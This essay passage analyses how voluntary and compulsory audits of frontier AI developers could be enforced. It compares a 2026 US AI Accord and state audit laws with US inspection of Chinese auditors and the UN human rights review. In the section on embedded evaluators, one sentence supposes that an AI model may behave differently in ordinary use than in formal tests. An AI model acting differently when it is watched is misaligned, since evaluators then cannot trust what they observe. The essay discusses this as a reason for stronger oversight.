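Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described the Accord as "nonbinding" after the meeting. The task force gained no power to penalize companies for missing deadlines. It can ask a company in January why it has no auditor, and that may put some pressure on the company, because the task force also has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February.

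### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something more demanding. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

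An embedded evaluator has standing access inside a developer, whereas a testing institute usually receives a particular model for a particular test. An evaluator present during training can notice dangers before a model goes on sale, when the EU's market-based duties are weakest. The evaluator could also watch the model during months of ordinary work inside the company, where it may behave differently than it did in a formal test.

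How much an evaluator sees depends on the terms of access. An evaluator with a desk and a staff pass may still have no right to read training records, attend the meeting that decides on a release, or publish a finding. No statute requires either company to keep its promise, so each can decide what access to give and when to end it, unless it has signed a contract that says otherwise. A contract could make withdrawal harder, for instance by fixing a minimum term or requiring the company to announce publicly when it removes an evaluator.

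American regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, and a bank cannot remove them for reaching conclusions it dislikes. Even so, Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings in 2014 which suggested that colleagues assigned to Goldman Sachs were reluctant to challenge it. An AI evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to stay on site would presumably feel more pressure than a bank examiner. The most persuasive evidence that embedded evaluation works would be an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding and keeps the same access afterwards.

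### Compulsory audits in Illinois and California

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo an independent safety audit every year from 2028. Crowell & Moring single out Illinois for this, since the other new state laws they describe require companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

The Illinois audit resembles the third layer of the Accord, but a developer cannot abandon a statutory duty because the president has changed or the audit has become inconvenient. It could escape the duty only by leaving the state's jurisdiction, which would be awkward for a company that sells nationwide over the internet. The company would have to block nearly 13 million people and cut off the Chicago offices of its national customers.

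Fines under state AI laws give companies less reason to comply. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual sales of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.2 billion.

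A small fine can still matter if the violation has other consequences. A company that skipped a compulsory audit would have broken the law and would have to admit this to customers, insurers and investors, whereas one that skipped a voluntary audit could say it had changed its policy. If a company's model later caused harm, a missed compulsory audit might also help the victims' lawyers show negligence.

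California has concentrated on the auditors. According to Crowell & Moring, laws signed there in the autumn of 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. The two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, were introduced in 2025. In its original form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report misconduct by them. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits.

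The original SB 813 was meant to raise B, the benefit that only participants receive. A developer that fears a large damages claim might value legal protection far more than it fears a $1 million fine. But the protection would be dangerous if certificates were easy to get, because injured people would lose some of their power to sue and gain little safety in return. It is therefore important to validate the auditors. Illinois requires the company to hire an auditor, and California's approach addresses whether the auditor is competent.

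### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants federal law to displace state AI laws, a process called pre-emption. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) traces the June order back to a December 2025 order on pre-emption, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress.

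The administration has tried both. According to Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That shows the administration will side with a developer against a state, although the case concerned discrimination, not safety audits.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which would create federal rules for AI and temporarily suspend certain state laws.

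The same week, OpenAI made a different proposal, that federal law adopt the requirements of recent and pending state laws. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "reverse federalism". Developers would find one national rule simpler to follow than several state rules, but the effect on the public would depend on what the national rule contained. A federal law that copied the Illinois audit requirement would extend it to the whole country. If federal law instead suspended state laws and offered only a voluntary framework, it would abolish the Illinois requirement, the strongest audit duty in the United States, before the first audit took place.

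Crowell & Moring also mention the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require internal risk management and independent evaluation. It therefore resembles both the Accord and the state laws. After January 2027, any federal override of state laws will need Democratic votes, and Democrats seem unlikely to support one without getting binding federal duties in return.

### Arguments for voluntary schemes

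The best argument for the Accord is its speed. Its signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing. The EU could not enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models for two years, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Frontier models change so much in two years that a slow rule may take effect too late to prevent the danger it was meant for.

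Voluntary schemes can also make better use of what developers know. Mondaq's analysis points out that developers have technical knowledge regulators lack, and that a law prescribing each safeguard would soon be out of date. This is a sound objection to detailed rules but a weak one to compulsory audits in general, because a statute can require a competent audit and leave the methods to the auditor, as the analysis suggests.

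Trust is a third consideration. A developer may show a raw, embarrassing result to an institute that only wants to understand it, but hide it from an agency that could use it to impose a fine. Australia's joint committee accepted this reasoning when it proposed that regulators should not use companies' own incident reports to punish them. The 2025 repairs are also consistent with this reasoning, since OpenAI and Anthropic shared unfinished safeguards with institutes that had no power over them.

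Voluntary practice may also become something like an obligation. Schwab and colleagues report that some practitioners think shared tests and standards can create market expectations that work like regulation. For example, a bank might refuse to buy an unaudited model. The Accord could create such expectations, but only if customers can tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

### Arguments against them

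Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that customers will not be able to tell a rigorous assessment from a lenient one. The Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, agree to a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Another could pay for a much harsher examination, and both would have met the same commitment under the Accord.

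Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably gain from strict entry requirements, but her criticism is consistent with Mondaq's analysis and the Accord's text. Financial auditors answer to a regulator that inspects their work, and the Accord has no equivalent.

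An auditor chosen by the developer it audits may be reluctant to report unwelcome findings. There are only a few frontier developers, so each one is a large part of the market for frontier audits. An auditor that advised one of them to cancel a release might lose that client and deter the others from hiring it. Having a public body assign auditors would weaken this pressure, and so would requiring a company to explain publicly why it replaced one.

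The other main weakness is that a company can leave, or do less than it promised. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all sixteen using public evidence. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was only 53 per cent, and just 17 per cent on protecting model weights from theft. Since the study could count only what companies disclosed, some may have done more than their scores suggest, particularly on security, where they have reason to keep some measures secret. The wide spread still shows that some companies did much more than others to keep the same commitments.

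### What might make the companies keep their promises

The Accord has no penalty, but a company that ignored it might fear other consequences, such as Congress responding with a law. The Accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

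Suppose, using invented numbers, that the promised audit costs a company $20 million and a compulsory regime would cost it $200 million. If breaking the promise raises the chance of a compulsory regime by 15 percentage points, the expected cost of breaking it is $30 million, and the company does better to keep it. But six companies signed, and Congress might hardly notice one defector. If the chance rises by only 5 points, the expected cost is $10 million, and the company does better to break its promise. All six may reason the same way, so a general threat of legislation gives the industry as a whole a stronger incentive than it gives any one company. Publishing the name of each company that misses a deadline would help, because a single defector would be easier to notice.

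This threat also works only while legislation looks likely but has not yet passed. The administration has weakened it by promising not to stifle AI, but the Democratic victory in November and the new state laws have strengthened it.

Existing law could also give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as consumer deception, and it might do the same to a developer that advertised independent audits but did not have them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four heads of Trump's task force, so he will hear the companies' promises directly. However, the Accord's vague wording would make a deception case difficult, and Ferguson serves a president who prefers to let companies police themselves.

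Procurement gives governments more direct leverage. Schwab and colleagues describe how Japan requires testing from companies that want to sell generative AI to the government. The requirement applies only to those companies. The US government is a far larger customer and could demand a completed audit from every AI supplier.

The US government has shown that it will use contracts to punish a developer, though not for resisting oversight. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The episode suggests that the government can seriously hurt a developer that depends on federal contracts, but also that it may use this power to loosen a company's safety limits. Officials who rely on a model for military work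 would also hesitate to cut it off for lack of an audit.

Export controls are stronger still, because they apply to a developer's sales to everyone abroad. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic evidently complied, since the EU then waited months to test Mythos. This is the clearest evidence that the government can quickly stop one of the country's most powerful AI companies from supplying a model. Anthropic could not easily escape the controls by moving abroad, because its staff, its data centres and most of its investors are in the United States.

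The restriction served national security, however, and did not make Anthropic accept any inspection. In the same month Trump signed the order that disclaims any compulsory licence for releasing a model in the US. The US government therefore has the power to enforce audits on its developers but has chosen not to use it. It could do so without a new voluntary accord, for instance by permitting exports only of models whose developers have completed an independent audit. That would make the Accord's third layer a condition of selling abroad, and companies that refused could lose most of the world's customers.

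## US inspection of Chinese auditors: access won by the threat of delisting

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts checked by an independent auditor. In 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors choose some of an accounting firm's audits and read the working papers, where the auditors record what they examined and why it satisfied them. Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies must accept these inspections too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, supervises the board.

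According to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, more than 50 jurisdictions complied and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not. DLA Piper (2022) explains that Chinese authorities invoked laws on state secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) reports that China's securities regulator also issued rules in 2009 that limited what American regulators could do. Chinese auditors risked breaking Chinese law if they handed over their papers and broke American law if they did not. Even an honest company with a willing auditor could not solve this, because the Chinese government was refusing access.

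In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the "Big Four" accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) for withholding papers it needed for fraud investigations. A judge ordered a six-month suspension in January 2014, but the firms appealed, and a year later they settled for $500,000 each. By settling, the SEC chose not to impose a suspension that would have left many large Chinese companies without an auditor and disrupted the audits of American companies with business in China.

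### A countdown that officials could not stop

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented much of its sales. That month the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, and the head of the PCAOB warned investors that American inspectors could not see Chinese audit papers. The Senate unanimously passed a bill on 20 May, according to Orrick's *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act Is Signed Into Law* (2021), and President Trump signed it that December.

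Under U.S. Congress' *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020), the penalty followed from a series of steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting or investigating auditors completely.
2. The SEC identifies every listed company that uses one of those auditors.
3. A foreign company on the list must disclose how much of it governments own and name any Chinese Communist Party officials on its board.
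4. After three consecutive years on the list, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and "over the counter" between dealers.
5. The ban ends if the company hires an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If the company then spends even one more year with an auditor the board can't inspect, a second ban lasts at least five years.

The PCAOB made its first determination against China and Hong Kong in 2021, so a ban could take effect in 2024 at the earliest. About 200 companies were at risk. Mayer Brown's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) puts the value of their US-listed securities at about $1.5 trillion.

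A ban would have hurt Americans who held those shares and the exchanges and banks that earned fees from them. Under Barrett's test, the threat should not have been credible, just as the threat to suspend the Big Four was not. But the Act required the SEC to impose the ban once its time limit had passed, so American negotiators could truthfully tell their Chinese counterparts that they had no power to waive it. Only Congress could, and neither chamber had recorded a vote against the bill. EU officials, by contrast, must decide each time whether to use their power to withdraw an AI model.

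However, the countdown starts only if the PCAOB decides that its access is incomplete, and it could call partial access complete if it wanted to avoid a ban.

Congress later shortened the countdown from three years to two. The Senate had voted for this in June 2021, but it became law only on 29 December 2022, after China had given way. The new law therefore cannot have caused the concession, though the prospect of it may have helped, since passing it earlier could have brought the first bans forward to 2023.

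### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

China gave way in stages. In April 2022 its securities regulator moved to ease its rule on accounting inspections, as GlobalCapital's *The week in review* noted. The PCAOB had opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March, and the regulator began passing on documents for them in April. On 26 August the board signed a Statement of Protocol with the regulator and China's finance ministry. It met three conditions that the board had set for complete access:

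- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Inspectors see complete working papers, without redactions, and can keep the information they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in an audit.

The board then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They examined eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The board chose kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises. It told the authorities and the firms which audits it had chosen only after the protocol was signed. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit. They also had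 documents transferred to the board halfway through and again at the end, to test whether the papers would leave Chinese control.

On 15 December the board voted that it had obtained complete access, which cancelled the first year of the countdown.

This was a demanding test, because the board chose difficult cases and could change its selection as it learned more, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen later. The authorities knew that the listings of some 200 companies depended on those nine weeks, so they had a strong reason to cooperate while the work lasted. The work also took place outside the mainland, and the National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* described visits to the mainland as important for the system's future.

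### What the inspectors found

The board's chair, Erica Williams, warned that the decision was not "a clean bill of health for firms", Malay Mail (2022) reported. According to the inspection reports of May 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they examined and in three of the four by PricewaterhouseCoopers. Such a deficiency means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

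The board found problems in seven out of eight audits, which is much worse than the share of about 40 per cent across all the firms it inspected in 2022. But eight audits are a small sample, and the board had looked for risky ones. It also said the number of problems was typical of first inspections in other countries.

For the next round, the board aimed to review audit firms whose clients made up 99 per cent of the market value of US-listed companies with Chinese or Hong Kong auditors. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the firms were using the first reports as a guide and preparing to give inspectors as much detail as possible, which could improve the audits or only the paperwork.

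A Chinese firm that gives inspectors full access can go on doing poor audits without restarting the countdown to its clients' delisting. To make firms act on its findings, the board uses its ordinary powers. It gives a firm a year to correct weaknesses in its quality controls and publishes them if the firm doesn't, and it can also fine firms or bar them from auditing US-listed companies. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests. In July 2025 it permanently barred Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, and its only partner, and fined them $75,000 over audit work for Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The threat of delisting gave the board access to the files that such cases depend on, but the Centurion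 penalties came five years after the Luckin scandal.

### The state-owned companies that left

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, Sinopec's subsidiary Shanghai Petrochemical, China Life and the Aluminum Corporation of China. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) notes that the SEC had already identified all five under the Act.

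The state-owned companies had little to lose by leaving New York. They were also listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, where nearly all their shares were, and less than 1 per cent of PetroChina's share capital traded in New York. They could borrow from state banks, and their controlling shareholder, the Chinese government, objected to the inspections. Staying would also have been riskier for them because their audits were more likely to contain what Beijing regards as secrets.

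Many private internet companies, by contrast, had sold shares only in New York, to investors who paid in dollars. Suppose a ban would cut the value of the shares traded there by a fifth. Shareholders in a company worth $100 billion would lose $200 million if 1 per cent of its shares were traded in New York, and $20 billion if all of them were.

Alibaba and JD.com had both added Hong Kong listings by 2020, so their investors could have moved their shares there, though that market was smaller. PDD, the owner of the shopping site Pinduoduo, had no second listing in 2022, and many smaller companies could not have met Hong Kong's requirements. A few companies with large operations abroad hired auditors that the PCAOB could already inspect. The drugmaker BeiGene, for example, hired an American firm.

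The state-owned companies show the main weakness of a market-access condition, which is that the companies with the most to hide may be the ones that leave. The board did examine some audits of large state-owned enterprises that autumn, but it cannot require further inspections once a company stops selling shares to Americans.

Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, announced in January 2023 that they would leave the New York exchange, after the board had confirmed its access and the immediate threat of delisting had passed. That threat therefore cannot have been the only reason state-owned companies left. They may have decided that a New York listing was no longer worth the trouble.

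### Why China gave way

In a statement from the PCAOB (2022), Williams said that access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created through the Act. She had an interest in saying so, and there are at least three other explanations for the access.

Falling share prices may have pushed China towards a deal. By mid-March 2022, an index of Chinese companies listed in the US had lost about three-quarters of its value in 13 months. On 16 March a committee led by China's vice-premier, Liu He, promised to support overseas listings and reported progress in the audit talks. The index rose by about a third that day. Within weeks, China's regulator moved to ease the inspection rule.

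This is largely compatible with Williams's explanation, because the SEC had begun naming companies under the Act that same month, which helped cause the fall. China's own campaign against its internet companies also caused a good deal of it. An earlier episode helps somewhat to separate the two explanations. In 2011, accounting scandals sank the shares of many Chinese companies listed in the US, but there was no countdown to delisting, and China still kept the inspectors out. However, those companies were much smaller, so Beijing had less reason to rescue them.

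Beijing probably cared more about keeping existing investors and the option of raising money later than about raising new capital immediately. Chinese companies raised very little in New York in 2022, largely because Beijing had tightened its own rules on foreign listings the year before.

The third explanation is that China was conceding less than before. Didi, a ride-hailing company with detailed data on people's movements, had left New York in June 2022 under pressure from Chinese regulators. Then the five state-owned companies announced their departure. China could open the remaining audits knowing that future inspections would reveal less of what it most wanted to protect.

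The timing still suggests that the Act led China to agree, since China had refused inspections for more than a decade and then accepted them in the second year of a three-year countdown to delisting. But the threat worked when the Chinese government was already worried about its markets and had moved some of its most sensitive companies out of US inspectors' reach. The same deadline might have achieved less in a year when Chinese shares were rising.

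### A weaker board

The agreement has lasted. In October 2026, Demetrios Logothetis became the first head of the PCAOB to visit mainland China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

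The quality of the access is in doubt. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported in February that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had told senators that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. These suspicions are a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of a breach.

The board has changed more than the agreement. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the plan failed because it broke the Senate's rules for budget bills. Williams left that July. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, and three new members. It also cut the board's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). In August the board said it would close the office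 that represented investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the suspicion that inspectors are under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. If so, this also matters for China, because the delisting countdown can restart only if the board is willing to report that it lacks access. The threat would formally be as strong as in 2022, but China would have less reason to fear it.

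Logothetis also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which he says could let the board inspect more of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That may be sensible in the United States, but in China it could weaken the protocol's first condition in practice, since a firm could protect a sensitive client by rating that client's audit as low-risk. The board would need to keep choosing some audits without the firm's advice.

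The board's powers over foreign accountants also face a court challenge. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants living in Southeast Asia sued the board in November for requiring them to fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions. Even if they win, the board could still send staff abroad to take testimony, as it did in Hong Kong, but with a smaller budget it could afford fewer trips.

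### What another overseer could copy

Any legislature can set a fixed deadline, make the penalty automatic, and require the overseer to check every year whether it still has access, so that a party cannot cooperate once and then stop. If China obstructs an inspection, the PCAOB can immediately consider a new determination rather than wait for the end of the year. Two years of lost access would now be enough for a ban.

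The size of the threatened loss is harder to copy. Chinese companies had few other places to find so many investors, and Hong Kong could replace New York for only some of them. Australia could write the same countdown into its planned law on frontier AI, but a developer that left would lose only its Australian customers. The US could threaten a much larger loss, for example by letting a developer raise money on American exchanges only if its external auditors had full access to its models. A developer that relied on private investors could ignore such a rule, so the rule would have to cover private fundraising as well. It would probably also be harder to get through Congress than the 2020 Act, which threatened foreign companies that had few defenders in Washington.

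The penalty must also stop when the party complies. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to restrict access to American capital markets for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. There may be good security reasons for that, but a company that expects to lose its listing anyway gains little by having its auditor inspected. If enough companies came to expect delisting, China would have less reason to keep letting the inspectors in.

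## The UN human rights review: attendance without penalties

Congress could make China open its auditors' files because Chinese companies wanted American investors. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, has no comparable benefit to withhold, yet all 193 UN members appeared before it in each of the first three cycles of the Universal Periodic Review (UPR). The UPR is a peer review, in which states take turns being examined by other states. It covers a state's whole human rights record, even if the state has ratified few human rights treaties.

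### How a review works

The General Assembly created the review in 2006, and the Council adopted detailed rules in *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007). The Council drew lots to decide which states went first and then followed alphabetical order. A cycle took four years at first and now takes about four and a half, so governments know well in advance when their turn is.

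Reviewers work from three documents:

- the state's own report, of up to 20 pages
- a compilation by the UN human rights office of what UN bodies have found, of up to 10 pages
- the office's summary of submissions from campaign groups and others, also of up to 10 pages

The session lasts three and a half hours. The state presents its record, and other governments question it and make recommendations. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the Council. Campaign groups may attend but cannot comment until a later meeting, when the Council adopts the report.

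Before that meeting, the state decides which recommendations it supports. The Council "notes" the others, along with the state's comments, and cannot overrule the state. UPR Info (2026), a Geneva organisation that follows the process, describes the adoption as the point when a state publicly commits itself before its peers. The next review should examine what the state did in response to the previous one.

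A state therefore attends, answers and acts on the recommendations it likes. It does not have to give access, because the UPR does not send anyone to inspect a prison or read police files.

### Why states kept coming

A government gives up little by taking part. It writes its own report, picks its own delegation and controls its own replies. Attending also doesn't imply guilt, since every state is reviewed on the same calendar, with the same page limits and the same amount of time. A government that the Council has singled out for an inquiry can complain of persecution, but that complaint is harder to make about a review that every state undergoes.

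Staying away embarrasses a government most when every other government attends. Suppose that attending leaves a government 10 points worse off, after any benefits, and that a lone absentee loses 30 points in reputation. If absentees share that loss equally, two would lose 15 points each and still do better to attend, but four would lose 7.5 each and do better to stay away. Near-universal attendance can therefore sustain itself without a formal penalty, but it could collapse after a few defections, especially if one absentee is powerful enough to make absence respectable.

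| Cycle | States reviewed | Irregularities |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2008–2011 | 193 of 193 | Cape Verde submitted no national report |
| Second, 2012–2016 | 193 of 193 | Israel missed its date and came nine months later |
| Third, 2017–2022 | 193 of 193 | Israel skipped the meeting that adopted its report |
| Fourth, 2022–2027 | still under way | the United States missed two dates; the Council postponed the reviews of Ukraine and Myanmar |

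The Council's president gave the first figure in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the President of the Human Rights Council* (2013). UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) also counts 193 states over the first two cycles, and Xinhua's *UN urges U.S. to re-engage in human rights review process after no-show* (2025) confirms that all of them had completed three reviews. Iran, Syria and North Korea were among them.

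### Israel misses a review and returns

Israel broke off relations with the Council in March 2012, after the Council ordered an inquiry into Israeli settlements in the West Bank. On 10 January 2013 Israel asked to defer its review, and on 29 January its delegation did not appear. The other states adjourned the review and held a meeting of the Council instead, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation.

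The Council regretted Israel's absence, called on it to cooperate and moved the review to the autumn, as UN News' *In face of non-cooperation, UN calls on Israel to take part* reports. It also told its president, the Polish ambassador Remigiusz Henczel, to take "all appropriate steps" to bring Israel back. In practice he could do little more than send letters, which he did in February and May. The Israeli ambassador, Eviatar Manor, first replied that he had passed the letter to his foreign ministry, and later that he wished to cooperate.

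Under its rules, the Council is to address "persistent non-cooperation" as appropriate after exhausting "all efforts to encourage a State to cooperate". The rules don't specify how long a refusal must last to count as persistent, or what the Council may do about it. A delisting law with a fixed deadline gives officials much less room to wait.

States disagreed about how to apply this rule when the Council debated Israel's absence in June 2013. According to UN Geneva's *Council Considers Outcome of Universal Periodic Review of Serbia* (2013), Tunisia and UPR Info said Israel's conduct already counted as persistent non-cooperation. Pakistan, speaking for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, wanted the review to go ahead even if Israel stayed away. The United States stressed that the review should be universal and hoped Israel would attend. The Council kept the October date and imposed nothing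 on Israel.

Governments friendly to Israel had more influence. Germany's foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, warned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that another boycott would do "severe diplomatic damage", according to DW's *Israel returns to UN Council* (2013). The United States also pressed Israel to attend. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel agrees to return to UN Human Rights Council* reports that Netanyahu decided to take part less than 48 hours before the session.

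JTA's *Israel renews cooperation with U.N. Human Rights Council* (2013) reports that, in return for Israel's cooperation, Western states agreed to stay out of debates under item 7, the Council's standing agenda item on Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. They also agreed to work for Israel's admission to the Western group of states in Geneva. By December, that group had invited Israel to join, according to Pfeffer's *Israel to join West at UN Human Rights Commission* (2013).

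Pressure and concessions from allies probably persuaded Israel to attend. Manor told reporters that Israel had come because the review was "a universal mechanism", which gave the allies a good argument, but the review had been just as universal in January, when Israel stayed away. The concessions set an awkward example, because another government could conclude that by missing one review it can win concessions for attending the next.

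Israel supported none of the 238 recommendations it received at its session. It promised to examine 231 of them, which *Occupation and Democracy* (Aufderklamm, 2013) calls a common diplomatic way of rejecting recommendations.

### The United States stays away twice

The United States underwent reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020. The first Trump administration left the Council in 2018 but still took part in the 2020 review. Leaving the Council does not exempt a state, because the review covers every UN member. A government can withdraw from many treaties, but it would have to leave the UN to formally leave the UPR.

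President Trump withdrew the United States from the Council again in February 2025, and in August his government announced that it would also skip the review. US officials said that taking part would imply endorsement of the Council, and that they would not accept lectures on human rights from members such as Venezuela, China and Sudan.

The US did not attend its review on 7 November 2025. The Council reused its 2013 approach, which Henczel had said would be a precedent. It called on the US to cooperate, asked the Council's president to encourage this and postponed the review for a year. Nobody requested a vote. According to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2025), China complained that the Council's text was too weak because it did not explicitly urge the US to submit a national report. The European Union said the review was effective because it was universal.

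The US stayed away again on 10 November 2026. The State Department said it gave "no credibility to the agency", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). The Council again expressed regret and moved the review to its session of 18–29 January 2027, as dpa-AFX's *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026) reports. Its decision referred to "continued non-cooperation" rather than "persistent non-cooperation", the term in the rules. The cycle ends in 2027, so the Council can't postpone much longer without accepting that the US has skipped its review in this cycle.

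In 2013 Israel had powerful allies that wanted it to attend and could offer it something. No ally has similar leverage over the United States. The Council has little left to take away, since the US has given up its seat and has not attended other countries' reviews since January 2025. The threat of a damaged reputation is also weak against a government that rejects the authority of those judging it.

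The American absence could still damage the review even if it does not harm the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues that other governments will start to treat attendance as optional. That had not happened by November 2026, when the US was still the only state to have refused a whole review. But Nicaragua attended its 2024 review and then refused to comment on the resulting report, which suggests some governments are already testing how much they can leave out.

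Human Rights Watch wants the UN human rights chief to brief the Council on the United States in March 2027, with campaign groups and victims taking part. This would make it somewhat harder for the US government to avoid criticism by staying away, but would not require it to answer anyone.

The Council could review an absent state, as Pakistan proposed in 2013. Two of the three review documents need nothing from the government, and campaign groups had sent in 155 submissions on the United States. The legal obstacle is that the General Assembly's founding resolution calls for "the full involvement of the country concerned". The Council treats that as a condition of holding the review, so any government can stop its own review by not attending. The Council could instead read the phrase as a right to be heard, which a government gives up if it doesn't attend. An absent government would then lose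 control over its replies, and that control is one reason to attend. But nobody would be there to accept a recommendation, and some states might trust the process less if it became more like a trial.

### What happens to the recommendations

States accept roughly three-quarters of the recommendations they receive. Serbia accepted 122 of 134 in 2013, or 91 per cent. These rates are a weak measure of how far a government is willing to change, because it can easily accept a recommendation to continue its efforts on education, while accepting one to abolish the death penalty might require a political fight.

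Implementation is a better measure. UPR Info's *On the road to implementation* (2012) found that about 40 per cent of recommendations were partly or fully implemented two and a half years after a review. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) put the share at 48 per cent after the same interval. The 2014 study drew on 165 mid-term assessments and more than 11,500 recommendations, according to Universal Rights Group's *The UPR Mechanism*. *Beyond promises* collected the views of governments, national human rights institutions, campaign groups and UN agencies, which sometimes contradicted one another.

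The 48 per cent includes partial implementation, so a government that had only begun a reform could count. The figure doesn't show what governments would have done without the review, and some presumably accepted recommendations for reforms they had already planned. UPR Info promotes the process, so it has some reason to judge generously, although it did not rely on governments alone. I think the study is fair evidence that many recommendations get some follow-up, but not that the review caused half of them to be carried out.

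Governments also seem to act most on subjects where change threatens them least. Women's rights, children's rights and justice produced the most action, while freedom of movement, land rights and the death penalty received the least follow-up, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2016).

### Easy questions from friends

Critics complain that governments use the review to protect their allies. States other than the one under review share 140 minutes of the session, so if 100 want to speak, each gets 84 seconds. When allies use their turns for compliments, less time is left for states that want to criticize.

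At the Council's meeting on Serbia in June 2013, Cuba congratulated Serbia on its spirit of cooperation, and Laos praised its visible efforts. It was a Dutch campaign group, COC Nederland, that raised the authorities' ban on a Pride march in October 2012. States did make some criticisms, but Romania's concerned the rights of Romanians in Serbia, in which it had an obvious interest.

Statistical comparisons confirm that governments are more lenient towards their strategic partners. They also show that states accept criticism from a partner more often than nearly identical criticism from others. For example, South Korea and Mali both recommended that China move towards ratifying the main treaty on civil and political rights. China supported Mali's recommendation but only noted South Korea's.

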